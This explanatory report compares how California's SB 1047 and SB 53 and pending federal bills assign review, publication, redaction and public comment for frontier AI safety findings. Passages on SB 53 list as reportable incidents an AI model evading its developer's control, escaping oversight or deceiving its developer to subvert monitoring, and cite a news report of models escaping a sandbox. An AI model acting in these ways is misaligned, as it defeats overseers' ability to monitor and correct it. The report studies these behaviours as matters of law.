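# How US frontier AI oversight bills handle agency review, disclosure and public comment

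## What an oversight bill has to decide about review, disclosure and comment

Frontier AI oversight bills are US state and federal measures that put safety duties on companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, usually more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that trains one, and large developers, those above some level of revenue or spending, usually have extra duties. The bills address catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large property damage, though each sets its own figures. California's legislature passed the first prominent bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and members of Congress were still rewriting theirs in December 2026.

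Before releasing a model, a developer typically tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and writes down whether it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. That conclusion is an individual safety finding, because it concerns one model or one company. An auditor's verdict on a developer and a government order suspending a model are also individual safety findings. A rule, by contrast, binds all developers. Americans have had a general right to comment on proposed federal rules since 1946, but they have no such general right over findings. The wording of each bill therefore largely determines whether outsiders can object to a finding before a model is released.

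### Four choices in every bill

Drafters have to settle four things. Where a bill has no clause on one of them, general administrative law fills the gap.

- Who receives the safety documents?
- Does anyone have to approve them before the developer may go ahead?
- What does the public get to read, and what may the developer or the government cut out first?
- Who may respond before a decision, and does anyone owe them a reply?

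A developer can keep an assessment in its own files, send it to a state agency, an attorney general or a federal department, or show it to a private auditor. Some proposals rely on an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' safety work. The choice of recipient affects public access, because public records laws apply to government files and normally do not cover a document that stays within the company or goes only to its auditor.

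Pre-deployment approval means that a government body must clear a model before release. If approval isn't required, the developer can release the model without waiting for officials, who may still read the documents, ask questions and perhaps sue later. An emergency order is a narrower tool that lets the government suspend or restrict a model if it finds an imminent danger, but developers can otherwise release models by default.

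The bills' publication rules mostly cover two documents. A frontier AI framework is the developer's standing account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A transparency report accompanies a particular new model and is more likely to include an individual finding, though perhaps only in summary. Statutes also allow redactions on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety. Who makes the redactions matters a good deal, as does whether any official sees the unredacted text.

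Anyone can criticize a published report in the press, but the developer can ignore the criticism. A right to comment is worth more if people can use it before the decision is made and the decision-maker has to reply. A bill could require extensive publication without requiring anyone to read the public's responses. It could also require government approval based on a file that outsiders never see.

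### Why a rule gets public comment and a finding usually doesn't

If an agency wants every frontier developer to run the same test for biological-weapons assistance, it makes a rule through notice and comment. Section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, sets out the federal steps. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, giving the rule's legal authority and its terms or subject. It then lets "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments, and may also hold an oral session. After considering the submissions, it issues the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

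Section 553 does not expressly require agencies to answer comments, but courts do. In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015), the Supreme Court said that agencies must consider and respond to significant comments.

California's Administrative Procedure Act is more demanding on paper. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* describes a written comment period of at least 45 days, plus a public hearing if any interested person requests one at least 15 days before the period closes. The agency must summarize the timely comments on its proposal and explain how it changed the text in response to each one or why it refused. If the agency makes a substantial change that follows from the original proposal, it must allow another 15 days of comment.

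These duties have gaps even for rules. Federal agencies can skip notice and comment for interpretative rules, for general statements of policy, and where they find good cause. Section 553 doesn't cover military or foreign affairs functions. An agency could try to avoid taking comments on how developers should test their models by putting much of its position in guidance.

If the same agency reviews one company's test results and decides that the company may release its model, that pre-deployment approval would ordinarily be adjudication. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a "license" to include an agency approval, and licensing decisions produce orders, which are the product of adjudication. *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a primer for Congress (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021), explains that adjudication resolves disputes among specific individuals in specific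 cases, while rulemaking affects broad classes of unnamed people.

The distinction is older than the 1946 Act and is usually explained with two Supreme Court cases about Denver taxes. In Londoner v. Denver (1908), the city had assessed a tax against the residents of one district without offering an oral hearing, and the Court held that this denied due process. In Bi-Metallic (1915), state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, also without a hearing, and the Court found no violation. Londoner involved a fairly small number of people, each affected on individual grounds. So the Constitution may entitle a person to a hearing when the government decides that person's own case, but ordinarily not when it makes policy for everyone. The 1946 Act later gave the public notice of proposed policies and a chance to comment on them.

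This division of labor clearly makes sense for a tax assessment. It fits a finding about an AI model less well, because due process protects the company's own legal interest, while most of the people a mistaken finding would harm are not parties to the case.

An outsider gets very little by default when an agency decides about one company. The *Administrative Procedure Act* guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, notes that the Act prescribes "virtually no procedures" for informal adjudication, which the guide also calls by far the most common form of government action. Harrington and Sheffner list the few defaults, including a presumption that courts may review the final decision, a right to retain counsel, and notice of the grounds when an agency denies a request. Public comment isn't on the list, and a judge can't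 add it out of a sense of fairness, because courts may not require procedures beyond those in the Act, other statutes or the Constitution.

California's definitions have much the same effect. A "regulation" is a rule or standard "of general application", according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Rulemaking Process*. The rulemaking chapter also excludes a regulation directed to a specifically named person, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025). An agency action that settles the legal rights or duties of "a particular person" is a "decision", covered by a separate chapter on adjudication.

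A frontier AI agency could conceivably write a rule for one developer and take comments on it, because the federal definition of a rule covers statements of "general or particular applicability". According to ACUS, Congress apparently included the words "or particular" so that agencies could set rates or approve corporate reorganizations under the relatively flexible rulemaking procedure. In Anaconda v. Ruckelshaus, which Harrington and Sheffner discuss, a federal appeals court treated an environmental regulation as a rule although it would apply to a single company, partly because many other parties had an interest in it. But section 553 lets an agency skip public notice when it names the people subject to the rule and serves them personally, so this possibility is a weak reason to expect public comment on a finding.

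Many individual findings would never reach even informal adjudication. If a developer files its risk assessment and the agency only stores it, the agency has decided nothing. The Department of Justice (1947), in its manual on the then-new federal Act, reasoned similarly that accident investigations aren't adjudication, however formal they are, because they don't end in an order.

### Party hearings and public hearings

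A "hearing" in a bill can mean a party hearing, where the regulated company contests a decision about itself, or a public hearing, where outsiders may speak before the government decides. A bill could therefore guarantee the developer a full trial-type hearing over a suspended model without giving anyone else a role in it.

Formal adjudication gives parties the fullest hearing available in federal agency proceedings. They present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, usually before an administrative law judge, and the decision must be based on the record. Formal adjudication applies only when another statute requires such a hearing. According to the Department of Justice manual, a clause that merely authorizes an agency to hold hearings is not enough.

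The manual also explains that formal hearings are unnecessary where a decision rests solely on inspections, tests or elections, even if another statute provides for a hearing. Its examples include locomotive inspections and grain grading, on the reasoning that the surest way to grade grain is to have a skilled inspector test it. An agency might make the same argument about a model evaluation. I doubt the analogy would fully hold, since grain grading has settled standards and much of the argument about a frontier model concerns what its test results mean.

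Outsiders can sometimes join a party hearing. The federal definition of a party includes anyone with a legal right to join, and an agency may admit others for limited purposes. California's definition includes people the agency allows to intervene. An advocacy group would still need a legal right or the agency's permission, whereas in rulemaking it only has to submit its comments on time.

California's adjudication chapter, in the copy that the State Water Resources Control Board publishes for its own proceedings, also gives the public a right to watch hearings, although the presiding officer may close one to protect confidential information. That right doesn't include speaking, and an interested outsider may not write to the presiding officer about an issue in a pending case without notice to all the parties and a chance for them to take part. If such a letter arrives anyway, the officer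 must put it in the record and tell the parties about it, whereas in a rulemaking the agency would have had to answer it.

Legislatures can change all this. The federal Clean Air Act, for instance, requires permitting authorities to offer an opportunity for public comment and a hearing on operating permits for individual facilities. A drafter who wanted the same for AI models would have to write it into the bill.

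### What a records request would reach

Public records law only partly makes up for the lack of a publication clause in a bill. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask an agency for records it holds, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemptions relevant to frontier AI cover classified national security information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, some law enforcement records, and material that another statute protects. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court read the commercial exemption broadly, holding that business information is confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt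 parts.

California's Public Records Act works similarly for state and local agencies. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes the legislature's declaration that access to information about the people's business is "a fundamental and necessary right". According to the California Attorney General's summary of the law, a requester can ask orally or in writing, and the agency generally has to help make the request focused and effective. But California also protects trade secrets, and it lets an agency withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. Under that test, an agency could probably withhold a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons.

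If a bill required filing but had no secrecy clause, a requester would probably get a redacted document after some delay, and might have to sue for more. A public records exemption in the bill replaces that case-by-case argument with a category of documents that the agency need not release. A new federal statute that relies on FOIA's exemption for other secrecy laws must cite that exemption expressly, which makes such clauses easier to find. A successful request only gets the requester a document. It doesn't delay a model's release or require any official to respond to the requester's comments on the document.

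### An imaginary finding

An invented case makes the bills easier to compare. A developer finishes training a new frontier model. The developer's own tests show that the model gives material help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer adds safeguards, judges them adequate, and plans to release the model.

The finding combines a measurement of how much the model helps with a judgment that the safeguards reduce the danger enough. An outside biologist might accept the measurement but dispute the judgment, or might think the test missed the hard steps.

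Without a special statute, the finding stays in the company's files. No agency has it, so nobody can get it through a records request, and the release proceeds on the developer's assurance alone. If a law requires the developer to file the finding, an official can read it and FOIA or its state counterpart applies, but the agency makes no decision that anyone could comment on. A law requiring approval would create such a decision, and the developer could usually argue its case to the agency. The biologist could do so only if the statute allowed outside comment or the agency chose to accept it.

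If the agency proposed a general rule on what counts as an adequate safeguard, she would have a clear right to comment and could argue that the standard was too weak for models of this kind. But she might never learn that a particular model had met it.

### What is law in December 2026

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, while the president is still a Republican. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

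- Vetoed: California's SB 1047, in September 2024.
- In force: California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and effective since January 2026.
- Enacted after SB 53: New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and newer statutes in Illinois and California, the latter on auditing.
- Never enacted: the federal licensing and testing bills of 2023 to 2025.
- Pending in the House: the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors in November according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay from Politico.
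- Other federal proposals: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act.

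## California's SB 1047 in 2024: from a state AI division to the Attorney General

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and lawmakers amended it ten times before the end of August. The first version would have created a state office to receive developers' safety findings and publish summaries of them. The final version removed that office and would have required developers to publish redacted documents themselves and send their findings about particular models to the state Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

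SB 1047 called frontier models "covered models" and catastrophic outcomes "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its version of a frontier AI framework was called a "safety and security protocol".

### The Frontier Model Division

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Before training a model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. A developer that could exclude this would have made what the bill called a positive safety determination, and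 would have had to send the division a certification explaining its basis, under penalty of perjury.

A developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model unless an unreasonable risk remained. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and give the division a copy of its safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test the model.

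- If the tests supported a positive safety determination, the developer sent the division a certification with its test methods and results.
- If they didn't, the developer could release the model with reasonable safeguards, again provided that no unreasonable risk remained. It then had to file a certification every year, describing the model's hazardous capabilities, the test outcomes, and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent harm.

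Each of these certifications would have been an individual safety finding. The division would have had to review the annual ones, "publicly release summarized findings based on those reports", and publish anonymized reports of safety incidents.

The duty to publish covered "annual certification reports", but only models without a positive safety determination needed an annual certification. If a developer certified that its model was safe, the division apparently didn't have to tell the public why, although a mistaken finding of safety is probably the error outsiders would most want to catch. Outsiders could still have requested the document, since the February text had no public records exemption of its own and only the state's general exemptions would have applied.

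The division could not reject a certification or delay a release, and a developer could file its post-training certification up to 30 days after commercial use began. If the division disagreed with a finding, it could advise the Attorney General, who could sue. The division would also have written guidance on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response, but it could not suspend a model itself.

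The division's guidance on safety practices would have mattered more. Developers without a positive safety determination would have had to implement it, and their protocols would have had to meet any criteria it set. The bill didn't mention public comment on the guidance, but the division would probably have had to take comments anyway, because a standard that many developers must follow looks a lot like a regulation under California's definition.

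### What changed by July

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, according to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). By July 3 the bill had a slightly different title, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). It now placed the division in the Government Operations Agency, the parent body of the Department of Technology, under the direct supervision of a new Board of Frontier Models. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the board as a five-person panel.

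A later version of the bill dropped the positive safety determination. It required every developer of a covered model to give the division its protocol and certify compliance each year the model stayed in use, still under penalty of perjury. Because the division still had to release summarized findings from these certifications, the change largely closed the gap in the February text.

The July 3 amendments also removed what was probably the closest thing in the bill to pre-deployment approval. The deleted clause would have required a developer, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited third-party auditor before using a covered model or making it available. The auditor, though private, could in effect have blocked a release by withholding the certificate. Lawmakers replaced the clause with an annual audit, also starting in 2028, that a developer didn't have to pass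 before releasing a model.

### Anthropic's July letter

On July 23 Anthropic (2024), one of the companies the bill would have regulated, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It opposed the text as it stood and offered to support the bill if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. Several of these concerned who would review developers' work:

- abolish the Frontier Model Division;
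- have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the division;
- let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models, through notice and comment;
- before any harm occurs, let the state act only over a missing or unimplemented protocol, false statements about one, or an imminent catastrophic risk.

The argument was mostly about expertise. Anthropic said that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research, and that officials who had not built frontier models themselves could easily require the wrong things. It also said the division's mandate was so broad and vague that much would depend on the opinions or politics of whoever ran it. Anthropic preferred deterrence, with developers writing their own protocols and the quality of a protocol helping to determine whether the developer was liable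 if a catastrophe followed.

This is a serious argument against letting an agency dictate the content of protocols, but a weaker one against having an agency read them. The division could have received certifications and published summaries without prescribing any tests, and it might have gained some of the experience it lacked by reading the files. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in a less powerful regulator, although its proposal would have given the public a published protocol from every covered developer, which the July text did not require.

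The letter asked for notice and comment only on raising the thresholds. Outsiders could have used that procedure to argue about which models the law should cover, but the agency could not have responded by covering more.

### The August amendments

Wiener accepted much of this. He said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on August 16. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the division from the bill and moved what Calvin called its three most important jobs to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Calvin attributed the change to stakeholders' worries about institutional overhead.

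The amendments eliminated the division's duties to publish summarized findings and anonymized incident reports, along with the guidance on emergencies. The certification became a "statement of compliance" addressed to the Attorney General and was no longer made under penalty of perjury.

In exchange, developers had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports. Before August, according to Calvin, they would have sent the full documents to the division. The public could now read the developer's own text, but lost a state office that would have seen the full text and written about it. This probably made protocols more open to the public and findings about particular models less so, because the certification had been the main document containing such findings and no one now had to publish even a summary of it.

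LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of the bill dated August 19 and 22. The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28, and the Senate passed it on August 29. The final (enrolled) version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as some expensive modifications of those models.

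Under the enrolled text, the Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members from January 2026. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two more members. No member would have been allowed a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

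The board's main power was to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. The agency had to issue all of the following by January 1, 2027, and again every year:

- regulations updating the computing thresholds for covered models;
- regulations setting binding requirements for audits;
- guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties.

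The text did not require anyone to send protocols, audit reports or statements of compliance to the board or the agency. These bodies would have written the rules for safety work but might have seen only the work that developers published.

### What developers had to write, file and publish

Before training a model, a developer had to have its protocol in place and "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy. The protocol had to set out protections against critical harm, a testing procedure, and the conditions for shutting the model down, and be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish an updated redacted copy within 30 days of any material change.

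Outsiders could therefore have read the plan for testing a model before the model existed, but they could not have learned much about its results from that plan. The enrolled text also required less detail than the July version, in which the protocol had to identify the specific tests and the results that would be good enough. By August, the developer only had to record its specific tests and results before release and keep them, in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. Anthropic had complained that no one could list every test before a training run lasting months, which seems fair, but the amendment meant that the replicable details would be in the developer's own records instead of the shared protocol.

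The bill also required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor could see unredacted material as needed, and had to report on the developer's compliance, internal controls and any violations. The first audits would have come due up to a year before the agency's binding rules for auditors, so early audits would have relied on whatever counted as best practice.

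The third document, the statement of compliance, was due no more than 30 days after a model's first release or other substantive use, and then annually while the model remained in use. A chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement had to include:

- an assessment of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or materially enable;
- the outcome of the developer's pre-release assessment;
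- an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough;
- an account of how the signing officer had verified compliance.

This was the closest thing in the enrolled bill to an individual safety finding on file with the state, and developers didn't have to publish it.

| Document | What the Attorney General would get | What the public would get | Specific public records exemption |
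|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Redacted copy; full copy on request | Redacted copy, before training | Yes |
| Audit report | Redacted copy; full copy on request | Redacted copy, after each annual audit | Yes |
| Statement of compliance | Full statement | No required publication | No |
| Safety incident report | Report within 72 hours | No required publication | No |
| Detailed test records | No required filing | No required publication | No |

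Developers could redact a protocol or audit report only where "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law makes confidential. They made the redactions themselves, but the Attorney General could check them by asking for the full text, and Calvin expected audits to help prevent unjustified redactions. The bill gave readers no way to challenge a redaction. They also couldn't get the full text through a public records request, because the exemption covered any protocol or audit report that the Attorney General had obtained under these clauses.

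The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty from a developer for excessive redactions only if the violation also caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty would have been capped at 10% of the computing cost of training the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Without such harm or threat, the more likely remedy would have been a court order to publish the missing passages.

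The exemption did not mention statements of compliance. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any new limit on public access to official records, and the justification at the end of the bill refers only to unredacted protocols and auditors' reports. A reporter could therefore have requested a statement of compliance under the ordinary rules. The Attorney General might well have withheld much of it under the general exemptions, but would have had to justify doing so for that particular document. Oddly, the bill required publication of the general plan and exempted the full version from records requests, but allowed requests for the unpublished finding about a specific model. Nothing in the text suggests that the drafters intended this as a route to disclosure.

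Employees' complaints could also have made a disputed finding public. The bill protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk. Either official could then release the complaint or a summary of it, with redactions, if that served the public interest.

### What the public could have commented on

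The enrolled text has no clause on public comment, so California's general rulemaking procedure would have applied to the two sets of regulations and allowed anyone to comment on them. The bill also required the agency to consider "input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community, and government entities". That list doesn't name consumer or public-interest groups, though the word "including" means it isn't exhaustive.

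Comments on the auditing regulations could have been useful. Someone worried about weak safety findings could have asked the agency to require auditors to repeat a sample of the tests or explain each redaction they had accepted. Such a rule would have affected every later audit report, though the commenter would have had no say in the individual reports.

The agency and its critics could reasonably have disagreed about whether the annual guidance counted as a regulation. Developers only had to "consider" it, which suggests advice that an agency can issue without a comment period. But the guidance could include more specific requirements under the bill's duties, and a developer that ignored it would have had a hard time defending that decision in court.

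The bill also set no rules for how the board should hold its meetings. California's general open-meeting law would probably have let people attend and speak, and the bill's stated limits on public access applied to documents, not meetings. A speaker could have urged the board to reject a proposed auditing rule, but complaining about one developer's test results would have achieved little because the board had no power over them.

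The public had no right to comment on a protocol, an audit report or a statement of compliance, and often the government made no decision that a comment could influence. The developer wrote its protocol and decided whether to release the model. The auditor reached its own conclusions, and Anthropic noted in August that developers had to commission an audit but didn't have to adopt its recommendations. The Attorney General received a statement of compliance but had no duty to approve it or reply to it.

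Publishing the protocols might still have had some legal effect after a release. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and whether it was better or worse than those of comparable developers. Outside experts could have compared the published versions and sent their findings to the Attorney General. Those findings would have mattered only if a case reached court, where the parties would normally have been the state and the developer.

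### The imaginary finding under the enrolled text

If SB 1047 had become law, the imaginary developer whose new model gives material help to someone trying to make a biological weapon would publish its protocol before training the model. The outside biologist could read the general testing procedure, but the developer might well have cut the passages she knows most about, those on biological weapons, to protect public safety. She could tell the developer if she thought the tests missed the hard steps, but it wouldn't have to answer.

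After training, the developer assesses whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. She might dispute this judgment, because the bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and the developer could decide that most of what the model provides is in textbooks. Suppose the developer instead accepts that the model gives real help. The developer then records the tests and adds safeguards.

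The bill prohibited releasing a model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The developer would make that decision first, and could release the model the same day if it considered the safeguards adequate. The biologist would have no notice of the finding and no opportunity to contest it, and no official would have seen it.

The developer files its statement of compliance, including the assessment's outcome, within 30 days. The Attorney General may read it and ask for the full protocol. If the safeguards look inadequate, the Attorney General can seek an injunction in court, where the developer could defend its finding. The biologist might testify as an expert if one side wanted her. She could also request the statement as a public record, and might later get a heavily redacted copy.

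The next annual audit report might be the first published document to discuss the finding. But the auditor's task is to check compliance, so the auditor might report only that the developer carried out its assessment and took reasonable care.

Under the February text, the developer could not have made a positive safety determination, because the tests found a hazardous capability. It would have had to report the capability to the Frontier Model Division in its annual certification, and the division would have had to publish a summary of its findings. The summary could also have come months after the release, and the bill gave the biologist no right to comment on it. But a state office would have read the file, and the biologist would have had a public statement to dispute.

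### Anthropic's August letter and the veto

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It said the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

It named honesty as one benefit, because nothing at the time stopped companies from making misleading statements about their safety protocols or test results, and the public and lawmakers couldn't verify those statements. The bill would have prohibited certain false or materially misleading statements about a protocol. This would have applied only to statements developers chose or were required to make, and the enrolled text did not require them to say much publicly about a particular test result.

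Anthropic's remaining concerns in the letter were about state power before any harm had occurred. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding regulations for auditors, who had to judge compliance with every duty in the bill, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care. Anthropic feared that the agency could indirectly control developers' conduct through the rules for assessing it. That reading was plausible, and if it was right, the comment period on the auditing regulations would also have been more valuable to outsiders. Anthropic also objected to the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction under any part of the bill before harm occurred. Calvin's overview had called the bar for an injunction high, because existing California law requires a threat of irreparable injury.

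In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope rather than its oversight provisions. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

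The first objection was accurate about the bill's text. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the computing threshold each year, but the bill itself fixed the $100 million cost threshold for newly trained models, so it would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train. The second objection was less persuasive. Newsom wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but the bill's central prohibition concerned only unreasonable risks of critical harm, and a large model's capacity for such harm doesn't depend much on what most customers use it for.

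Newsom's veto message mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, when describing the bill, and didn't discuss redactions, audits, public records or public comment. He also said that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California might need to act without Congress. The veto therefore gives almost no indication of whether he would have accepted stronger state review or more disclosure in a bill with a different scope.

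*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations". On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help develop guardrails for AI (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). A state working group on frontier models followed, and its recommendations informed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which kept SB 1047's duty to publish a safety document.

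## California's SB 53 in 2025: published frameworks and confidential reports

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to summarize their findings about each new model when they release it. Developers must also report to a state emergency office about serious incidents and about risks from their internal use of models. The public can't read these reports. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

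### The working group's report

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led after the veto, finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on June 17, 2025.

The report's approach to transparency became known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the means to check their claims. Several people worked on both the report and the paper, including Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic.

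*California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, lists public participation as one of the pillars of the working group's report, alongside transparency, oversight and thresholds. The group also recommended third-party assessments, according to *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing.

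The advisory group published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments. Bommasani and colleagues list feedback analysis among their writing group's tasks, and they thank researchers in fields from computer science to law for early feedback. California's rulemaking procedure requires agencies to answer commenters individually when they make regulations, but the group was only advisory and did not have to do this. The comments also concerned general policy, not a decision about any developer's safety work.

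SB 53 was then a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0. On July 9, Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that drew on the working group's recommendations and added public disclosure duties for the largest companies.

### What developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model by the usual threshold of 10^26 training operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

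A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

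Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, among them:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- its mitigations, and how it reviews their adequacy before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
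- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- its response to critical safety incidents;
- risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these items. A developer could presumably satisfy the third-party item by explaining that it rarely uses outside evaluators. Because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, developers may have an incentive to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

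Developers can also change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. They must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore raise a danger threshold up to a month before outsiders learn of it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain red lines. If a framework contains such a commitment, SB 53 requires the company to explain a change to it but does not prevent the change.

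Frontier developers must publish the transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. All of them must include basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments of the model, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

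SB 53 requires developers to post at least a summary of an individual safety finding on a public website by release day, which makes this the bill's most useful clause for outsiders. SB 1047's final text did not require anyone to publish the comparable finding.

But the developer can publish the summary at the same time as it releases the model, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object first. The report must also contain "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". This is the closest SB 53 comes to public comment on a finding. An email address would probably meet the requirement, and the developer has no duty to reply.

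SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Neither prohibition covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

### What goes to the Office of Emergency Services

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) coordinates the state's response to disasters and cyberattacks. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

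*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that internal use matters because companies may run their most capable models in-house, with fewer safeguards, before the public gets anything comparable. It also warns that if a reporting duty depends on the company having done a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it badly. SB 53 has this weakness, although it does require a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and to follow that framework.

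OES also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which come in four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, or theft or modification of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

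A frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report can contain very little detail. On its form, OES must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

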